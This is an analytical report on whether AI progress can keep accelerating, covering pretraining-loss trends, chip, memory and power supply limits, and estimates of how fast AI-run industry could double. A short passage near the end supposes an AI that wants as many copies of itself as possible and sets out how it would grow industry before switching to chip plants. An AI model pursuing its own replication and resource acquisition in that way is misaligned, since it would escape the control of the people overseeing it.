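In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic and concludes that the company appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, plausibly because of AI. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate. If she is right, the most pessimistic economic estimates, which cap the speedup at about twofold, are hard to believe. But Anthropic was also adding chips rapidly, so this doesn't show how much AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

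### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), and some readers took the figures as a sign that software progress had sped up. To measure loss, a model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each token that comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

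In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

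The chart of loss against date is strong evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly, but it doesn't show that they needed less computation to run. A company can lower the loss by training a larger model, which uses more computation per token, or by finding better methods, which could reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would help to separate these two causes.

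gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no sudden improvement in research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In early 2026, it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then trained on chips it had not fully used before. On this account, part of the sevenfold change is a delay coming to an end, and the new rate may not last.

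The loss also omits the number of tokens a model writes for each task. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period when the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell several-fold a year.

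### Experiments that could decide the matter

An evaluator could fairly easily measure how quickly the compute and energy needed to run AI systems fall. Each year, they could find the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, run it on the same chips as its predecessors, and record the tokens, arithmetic and joules used per finished task. Doing the same for long agent tasks would show whether growing contexts cancel the reductions. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

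It is harder for outsiders to test whether the research needs more chips. An article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. AI companies could run Davidson's comparison by retraining with each year's methods on the previous year's computing budget. They could also give several groups of AI researchers the same number of copies but different amounts of computing power for experiments. If the groups with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many improvements, better software could keep increasing the number of copies long after the supply of chips stopped growing. If they found only about a tenth as many, increasing the number of copies would depend on new chips even when the copies were doing the research.

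## How fast chips, memory and power supply can grow

Companies that want more AI computing power in late 2026 are waiting mainly for memory and the most advanced chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tightest one in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth".

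A new chip can run copies of an AI system only once it has memory, space in a working data center and power. The number of copies can grow only as fast as the slowest of these four supplies allows, so speeding up the others adds no copies.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

The chips that do the arithmetic are cut from silicon wafers, discs that a factory (a "fab") etches with circuits. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre lines, which produce Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7, were running at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. By June 2026 they were producing up to 175,000 wafers a month, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026), and AI companies still wanted more.

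A new fab takes two to four years to build. By May 2026, customers had booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028 and all the output of an Arizona fab that TSMC had not started building.

For years, AI companies got more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025 to the four main American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). They could in theory have grown ninefold by taking the rest, but companies compete for the same few production lines to make the newest AI chips, and TSMC keeps some capacity for steady customers such as Apple even when others would pay more.

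The next step, advanced packaging, joins the logic to the memory on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm quoted in Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, projected that CoWoS capacity would grow 60–73% in a year, from about 75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of a further rise of more than half. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, which is still much quicker than building a fab.

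Packaging has therefore started to catch up. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, also using TrendForce's figures, projects that the shortfall will narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply.

Memory is probably the main limit on growth now. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. The same four designers took nearly all the HBM produced in the second half of 2025, so they could gain very little more by outbidding other buyers. Manufacturers could switch more of their DRAM lines to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. AI also already accounts for most of the demand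 for DRAM, so its share could not double even if people stopped buying phones and computers.

The shortage raised the price of some kinds of DRAM by more than 600% during 2025, and analysts expect it to shrink the computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory made up about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% over the same period, while logic's share stayed near 13–14%.

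Newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. Each chip therefore has more room for copies, but if the supply of memory is fixed, doubling the amount on each chip halves the number of chips that can be made.

Manufacturers have been slow to build new factories because earlier booms cost them money. During the pandemic, customers ordered more chips than they needed to be sure of getting enough, and the factories that chipmakers built in response ended up partly idle. Repeated slumps have cut the number of large memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although spending on AI was rising fast. Because factories take so long to build, those decisions limit the supply of chips in 2026.

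The companies are investing more now, but forecasts differ on when supply will meet demand. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expects it to do so in 2027. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the shortage could continue until 2030, though the company has some interest in customers believing that. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

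### From chip to running rack

Finished chips go into servers, which also need ordinary processors and memory. CNAS expects a shortage of these processors as agents do more work that graphics chips can't do, such as web browsing. Meta plans to keep some older data centres running longer because it can't buy new servers fast enough.

Buildings are less of a problem, because the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is less time than TSMC takes to build a fab. The servers inside are getting harder to power and cool. The IEA calculates that AI servers drew 11 times as much power for their size in 2025 as in 2020, and expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and its cooling system would have to remove as much heat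 as 30 gas boilers produce.

A site also needs transformers to bring the grid's voltage down, a connection to the grid, and generators somewhere to supply it. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the delays holding up data centres on a scale that runs to six years. The chart covers gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, as well as memory and packaging. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so a developer who orders one now joins a longer queue.

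Even a site with enough generation may need batteries, because the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Water limits growth less than power does. A water shortage can rule out a site, but operators can build elsewhere or use cooling that evaporates little water, though this takes more electricity.

### A forecast made in 2025

Dean's April 2025 forecast for the AI 2027 scenario combines the manufacturing links. It divides the growth of computing power into gains from better chips and gains from more chips.

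To estimate how fast chips improve, he compares Nvidia's Rubin with the H100. He expected Rubin to be about six times as fast but to use 2.4 times as much silicon, so each unit of silicon area would do about 2.5 times as much work. That is an improvement of 1.35 times a year over three years, the same as the historical trend.

For more chips, he assumes that packaging and memory output would each double every year. He then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which leaves about 1.65. Multiplying the two rates gives

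1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

and Dean uses 2.25 for the yearly growth of the world's AI computing power. His table shows how this builds up.

| Year | New silicon, in H100-sized chips | Performance per area (H100 = 1) | New H100-equivalents | Total at year end | Power for all AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million | 15 GW |
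| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million | 62 GW |

(The totals for 2025 and 2026 are slightly less than the sum of what came before.)

Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later count of about 20 million sold, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Dean rates chips by operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI uses only their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this choice usually makes little difference, so the two counts are roughly comparable. But the forecast was close partly because Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth. Dean assumed that the world's stock began 2025 at 8.5 million and grew 2.1-fold, while Epoch AI found that it tripled, which implies a start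 of about 6.7 million.

His forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026 therefore looks too low. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 20 million would become about 52 million by then.

Dean also misjudged how soon wafer supply could limit production. He thought this was very unlikely before 2028, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced lines in 2023 and some of those lines were partly idle. By 2026, TSMC was turning down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. His packaging estimate was more accurate, since growth of 60–73% in 2026 is about what he assumed.

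Once wafers became the limit, he expected the number of chips to grow about 1.25-fold a year instead of 1.65-fold. Better chips would still contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, so total computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year and double every 16 months instead of every 10. The wafer shortage has come early, so this slowdown could also come early.

There are few signs of it so far. The computing power added each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, though Epoch AI found sixfold growth for 2023. Epoch AI also finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but this could be chance or a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers. The total stock is also growing more slowly, at 2.6-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's earlier figure of an average 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of this drop is arithmetic, because the 2023 surge quickly multiplied a small stock, and if additions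 keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate must settle at the same figure.

Individual designers have also grown fast despite shortages. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million, reportedly because of a shortage of CoWoS packaging. Yet Broadcom, which supplies those chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second. The newer chips were more powerful, so the total computing power it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

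### More computation from each watt

Computing power can grow faster than the electricity supply because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's published power figures give the clearest example, and Epoch AI converted them into chips:

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
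| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

In two years, OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold and its electrical capacity 9.5-fold. Computing power per megawatt therefore rose 1.78-fold, or about a third each year.

OpenAI did not publish the number of chips, so Epoch AI estimated it from the gigawatts and the specifications of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. The gain per watt therefore reflects Nvidia's product range. According to Epoch AI's documentation of the method, an H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of a data centre's computing equipment. A GB200 accounts for about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s, or 1.76 times as much per watt. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number of chips from what OpenAI spent on renting them. The two methods nearly agree for 2025, but for 2024 the spending method gives 506,000, about 30% more than the power method.

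Computing power per watt has risen slightly faster at the biggest single sites. Since 2024, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates equal 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computing power per watt rises by about 43% a year. Dean expected it to rise by only about 16% a year for the world as a whole between 2025 and 2027.

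The power supply therefore has to grow by

growth in power = growth in computing power ÷ growth in computing power per watt

AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and computing per watt improves 1.35-fold, so AI needs about 1.9 times as much electrical power each year. This is consistent with the IEA's satellite tracking, which shows that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, or slightly more than doubled each year.

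A company that couldn't get more power could still grow by replacing its old chips with more efficient ones. If better software also cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the company could run about four times as many copies with that ability each year on the same electricity. It would still need a steady supply of new chips.

### How much electricity AI uses

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its 2025 edition, *Energy demand from AI*, gave nearly the same figure, 945 TWh. Investment has grown much faster than expected since then, but the IEA thinks equipment shortages will limit what companies can build before 2030. It sees room for a higher total after that.

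AI accounts for most of the growth in data centres' electricity use. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and the IEA expects their use to triple between 2025 and 2030. By 2030, AI-focused data centres will use about as much as all other data centres, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. These figures imply roughly 160 TWh in 2025 and 475 TWh in 2030, or an average draw of 18 GW rising to 54 GW.

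The IEA's forecast that power use will triple in five years implies growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If computing power per watt grows 1.35-fold a year, that would allow about 13 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2025. Growth in computing power of 2.5-fold a year would give nearly 100 times as much. Either the IEA's forecast is too low, or chips will improve faster than they have, or growth in computing power will slow sharply before the end of the decade.

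Other forecasts are higher. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, expected AI's power capacity in the United States to grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Dean expected the United States to reach 50 GW at the end of 2027. By mid-2026, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI. That is at least compatible with the 29 GW that Dean forecast for the end of 2026.

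AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) projects that world consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. If AI's use doubled in both 2026 and 2027, it would account for less than a quarter of that increase. If it kept doubling every year until 2030, it would reach about 5,000 TWh, more than a sixth of the world's 2025 consumption. For the next year or two, the difficulty is getting power to particular sites. After that, growth at the present rate would require a large expansion of the world's power stations.

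Making the chips takes electricity too, mostly in Asia. Spending on components gives a rough ceiling on how much. If a tenth of the $52 billion spent on components in 2025 had gone on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would have bought 52 TWh, about a third of what AI-focused data centres used. Electricity's true share of that spending is probably much smaller. Each chip needs this energy only once and then runs for years, so manufacturing increases the electricity needed for fast growth but does little to slow it.

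### What the money buys

As of May 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects that year, most of it on AI. According to the IEA, five large technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Epoch AI expects AI investment by all companies to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, well above the $600 billion in Dean's forecast.

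Epoch AI estimates that a typical data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so $1 trillion buys about 26 GW. Data centres of that capacity, filled with GB200 chips, would hold about 31 million H100-equivalents. This is very close to the 32 million that the world would add in 2026 if its stock grew from 20 to 52 million. The match is partly luck, since some of the money pays for buildings that will open later, but it suggests that the spending and the chip counts reflect the same expansion.

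Some of this spending pays for higher prices rather than more hardware. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned spending to higher component prices, and Meta raised its budget by $10 billion for the same reason, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. When factories are at full capacity, a bigger budget mostly affects which buyers get chips rather than how many are made.

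Money could become the limit within a few years. The big cloud companies' investment has been growing about 70% a year, and chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. At those rates, the computing power added each year can grow about 2.2-fold annually. Keeping up 2.5-fold growth would require spending to nearly double every year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to about $7 trillion in 2029. One trillion dollars is already almost 1% of the world's yearly output. Nobody could raise seven times as much unless AI was already making the economy grow much faster, as Epoch AI also concludes.

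In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five largest investors' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow to cover the gap, and Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. But borrowing makes the expansion depend on how much lenders expect AI to earn.

### Whether power will be the limit

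CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that power could limit American innovation. It cites an estimate that shrinking chip components produced 12–19% of American productivity growth from 1960 to 2019. The estimate shows how much an economy could lose if computing stopped getting cheaper, but it is not evidence that electricity will run out.

Waits for grid connections are so long that American developers have turned to generating power on site with natural gas. The IEA found that only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. A site without grid backup needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, which uses up more of the scarce turbines. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, while Dean forecasts that AI will need an extra 33 GW in 2027 alone.

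Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs, so its owner can afford to pay a lot for it. A gigawatt used around the clock at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $530 million a year, while the data centre itself costs $3.8 billion a year when spread over ten years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only about 12%.

Solar power could avoid the queue for turbines. Where panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average, a 1 GW data centre needs 5 GW of them, and about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through the night. If the panels cost $1 a watt installed and the batteries $150 per kilowatt-hour, the system would cost about $7.7 billion, a fifth of the price of the data centre, before any backup for cloudy weeks. The electricity would be expensive, but a company short of computing power might well pay for it. Putting the data centre in orbit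 would also avoid the grid, but it would need just as many chips, so it can't speed up growth while chips are the limit.

The cost argument is convincing that AI companies will eventually be able to get power, but it is weaker on how soon. Paying more moves one buyer up the queue for turbines or transformers without shortening it. Manufacturers have to expand to shorten the queue, and they may be as cautious as the chipmakers were. CNAS points out that the two shortages also affect each other, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build.

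In 2027, memory and wafers look more likely than power to limit the world's total AI compute, although power shortages will stop particular projects. After that, the new fabs will start producing, and power could easily become the main limit again.

An H100 costs more to rent now than it did several years ago, but a shortage of either chips or power would raise the price, so rental prices can't show which is the limit. The time between a chip's sale and its first use is a more useful measure. If that time lengthened while new fabs increased the chip supply, the bottleneck would have become power or buildings. If instead finished data centres had grid connections but empty racks, the bottleneck would still be the fabs. Epoch AI's satellite survey covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Combined with monthly delivery figures from the chipmakers, it could show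 which is happening.

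## Whether AI-run industry could make its own hardware, and how fast

Factories for chips, memory and turbines take years to expand and need people to build and staff them. If robots directed by AI could do this work, including making more robots, industry could grow without waiting for more human workers, and so could the supply of hardware for running AI copies. Forecasters call this an industrial explosion. The two most detailed estimates of its speed both suggest that fully automated industry could double about once a year. Both assume that the automation already works, and neither covers chip plants in detail, although an AI would need those most.

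### From directed workers to tiny machines

In 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought and Rose Hadshar described three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average ones in the same job, and Davidson and Hadshar expect good instruction to bring most people close to the best. They also expect companies to be better run, and office workers replaced by AI to take manual jobs, which could roughly double the manual workforce. Altogether, they expect physical output to reach about ten times today's level.

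Better-directed staff may be able to produce ten times as much in work such as bricklaying or repairs, where output depends mostly on the worker. They couldn't do so in an existing chip plant. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, for example, already run at about full capacity.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories make more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Davidson and Hadshar asked how fast it could double with today's physical technology but plenty of AI labour to design, plan and supervise. Using a couple of rough methods, they tentatively estimated about a year, rather than a month or a decade.

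Past growth is weak evidence of how fast the number of robots could grow, because companies have bought robots only for jobs that someone could program in advance. The number of industrial robots in use rose 9% in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). At that rate it would double in eight years. But China's stock doubled from 1 million to 2 million in the three years to 2024, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). China did this with human workers, though its robot makers could draw on steel, motors and chips from a much larger economy that was growing far more slowly. It would be harder for robots to multiply that fast if they also had to expand all the industries that supply them at the same pace.

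Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In the studies they cite, the cost of hardware halves after production has doubled 1 to 2.5 times, while energy technologies need 2 to 10 doublings and the economy as a whole about 3. When robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many. If the cost halves after every three doublings and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The robot population then grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take without any improvement.

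The third stage uses machines on the scale of molecules or cells. Small things can replicate faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their mass, which lets them take in materials more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the animals as a guide to how quickly robot numbers could eventually double, since animals have brains and can behave in complicated ways.

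In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that such comparisons prove physical things can double very fast, but considers them weak evidence about AI. A fruit fly makes only more flies, from food that other organisms produced. To replace industry, tiny machines would also have to build large, complicated products, and nobody has shown how they would make a chip.

### A two-industry example

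Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reached the one-year figure using government statistics. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder assumes that robots and AI have replaced every worker and estimates how fast the existing kinds of factories, mines and power stations could produce more of themselves. The method goes back to von Neumann, who in the 1930s worked out the maximum growth rate of such an economy, and to the economist Wassily Leontief, who compiled tables of what each industry buys from every other.

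An economy with only two industries shows how it works. One makes materials, including steel, concrete and electricity, and the other makes machines. Each uses up some of both products every year, partly to replace worn-out equipment. Each also needs a plant, built from both products, before it can produce anything. These amounts are invented:

| Needed per unit of yearly output | To make materials | To make machines |
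|---|---|---|
| Materials used up each year | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Machines used up each year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Materials built into the plant | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Machines installed in the plant | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose the economy makes 200 units of materials and 100 machines a year. It uses up 60 + 40 = 100 units of materials, leaving 100 for new plants. The existing plants contain 120 + 80 = 200 units of materials, so the remaining 100 are enough to expand them by 50% a year. The economy also uses up 20 + 10 = 30 machines, leaving 70, which is half of the 80 + 60 = 140 in existing plants. Both industries can therefore grow at 50% a year using only their own output. With continuous compounding, which Binder uses, they double in 0.69 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 years.

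No other mix can sustain a higher rate. At 60%, the economy would have to make at least 2.6 units of materials per machine to meet the demand for materials, but no more than 1.6 to meet the demand for machines. At 50%, the minimum and maximum are both exactly 2.

An economy that starts with the wrong mix will grow more slowly at first. If each year it made 200 units of materials but only 50 machines, it would have 25 machines left over to add to the 110 in its plants. The two industries could then expand together by only 23% a year, and the surplus materials wouldn't help. It would do better to expand machine-making first.

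For any number of industries, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*x* lists the output of each industry. Per unit of output, *A* gives the inputs each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for what wears out, and *B* the plant it needs. The maximum growth rate is the value of *g* at which every industry's output exactly covers these needs.

### What the American tables give

Binder filled in *A*, *B* and *D* for 398 American industries from 2017 data, then added robot factories and data centres. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, and replaces about 130 workers if matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The factories, mines and power stations cost far more than the robots and servers, so they largely determine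 the growth rate.

The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds each cost. The last column assumes wartime schedules, in which plants stop only for maintenance and similar reasons.

| Costs included | Plants used as now | Plants on wartime schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing added | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy added | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
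| Construction and delivery delays added | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people added | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar doubling times with free labour, from 1.0 year in France to 1.8 in Germany. The estimate may understate the cost of computing by half, because Binder's server does 30 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, almost twice the rated speed of eight H100s by Epoch AI's figures. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the wartime doubling time rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

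In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction almost 20%, compared with 5%. In the second part of the series, Binder simulates the transition from today's American economy while keeping people's consumption at its present level. With plants on wartime schedules and realistic construction delays, energy production takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. If new plants start work without delay, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

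The third part covers faster methods that already exist or were used in the past. Automated factories wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and they could use older processes that need more labour but less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 might be a better choice than a modern one if robots could staff it cheaply. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months. This is much more speculative than the one-year figure, partly because some of the savings come from making equipment cheaper and less durable, and the limits on doing so are estimates by the AI model Claude that aren't based on measurements.

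### The hardest factory to copy

Chip plants are a hard case for these averages. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte, which designs and builds them, puts the time from permits and design to the first wafers at about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. A large plant can contain 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for supplies such as gases, liquids and power. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to slow permits and to builders who don't work around the clock. Robots could work at night, and a government that wanted plants sooner could speed up the permits.

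Construction time alone does not rule out Binder's estimate. Materials arrive throughout the work, so on average they wait about half the construction time before they become useful, or about 19 months for a 38-month project. Binder calculates that output would still double in about a year and a half with a two-year wait for every structure in the economy and a three-month wait for equipment.

Long waits do limit what better factories can achieve. In a simplified one-industry economy,

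*g* = *k* × *e*^(−*gτ*)

where *k* is the growth rate with no delay and *τ* is the delay in years. If *k* is 1 and the delay is two years, growth falls to 0.43 a year. Making the factories twice as productive raises it only to 0.60.

Machines are a harder problem than buildings. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the wafer, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier (Tom's Hardware, *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*). ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, more than 44,000 staff and 535 systems sold in the year, including older types. ASML depends on the German optics company Carl Zeiss. According to an unsigned summary of the annual report on longform.social, Zeiss is a sole supplier whose capacity limits ASML's own, and ASML had lent it €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, partly to pay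 for expansion.

Nothing in this supply chain is growing at close to 100% a year. ASML's sales rose 15.6% in 2025, according to Dassen in *Message from our Executive Vice President and Chief Financial Officer*. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* forecasts sales of €34–39 billion for 2026, which would be growth of 4–19%. The top of ASML's range for 2030 sales is €60 billion, less than twice its 2025 sales, whereas five yearly doublings would multiply them by 32. A company that must hire people and fears overbuilding will expand more cautiously than robots with unlimited orders. Still, to keep up with an economy that doubled annually from 2025, ASML would have to make about 17,000 systems a year by 2030, and its suppliers would have to grow with it.

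Relying on so many suppliers is also a risk. If each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers had a 99.9% chance of doubling its output on time, and delays were independent, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only 0.6%. This exaggerates the danger, since some suppliers provide nothing essential and ASML could keep spare parts or find substitutes. But a plan that depends on every specialised part arriving on time will probably be held up by at least one late part.

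Once it has the machines, a new plant has to raise its yield, the share of its chips that work. At a 50% yield, it needs twice as many wafers per working chip as at 100%. Advanced wafers take about 90 days to pass through a plant, so engineers can wait months to see the full effect of a change. Binder assumes AI could cut such production times to a third, or about 30 days, but lists the gradual improvement of yields among the physical processes that AI can't eliminate. AI could run more tests at once and learn more from each, but a test that depends on an earlier result would still have to wait for it.

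Skilled staff are the remaining difficulty. A study covered in Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* lists seven requirements for a chip plant, including talent, nearby suppliers, land and reliable water. Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether AI could learn what the experts know without their help, and nobody has yet tested this at a chip plant.

### When the chip shortage would matter

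In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that building more plants at once could make up for long delays. But he added that he had not investigated chipmaking in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry. That is quite possible, because his transition model has only 71 industries and counts chips together with other electronics. The combined industry's output could appear to double even if the output of advanced chips barely rose.

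Robots might not need new advanced chips for a few years. If controlling a robot takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 running at its rated speed can control about two. Binder's first 20 million robots would then need 10 million H100-equivalents, half of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and a population of 300 million would need 150 million. But if each robot needed 100 times as much computation, the first 20 million would need a billion H100-equivalents, 50 times what had been sold by the end of 2025. That higher requirement can't be ruled out, because the range given by Binder's source for the brain figure spans four orders of magnitude.

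Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to scale up because they don't need EUV machines, ASML's most difficult product to make. But each copy of an AI system would need more silicon and electricity.

AI's computing power already grows faster than Binder's economy, but this is partly because chip designs have improved and AI has taken a larger share of existing production lines. Once that share can't rise further, making more chips requires more plants, and so more of the chipmaking machines whose sales grew 15.6%.

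Data centres also take up only 0.5% of output in Binder's economy, because that economy is set up to grow as fast as possible overall. An AI that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would eventually need far more data centres. Economic theory suggests the AI should still expand general industry first and switch to chips near the end, because a larger industry could build chip plants faster. This works only if the builders already know how to make every machine in a chip plant.

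### Robots and automated factories in 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000, while Tesla and the American start-up Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* reports over 22,000 for the same period.

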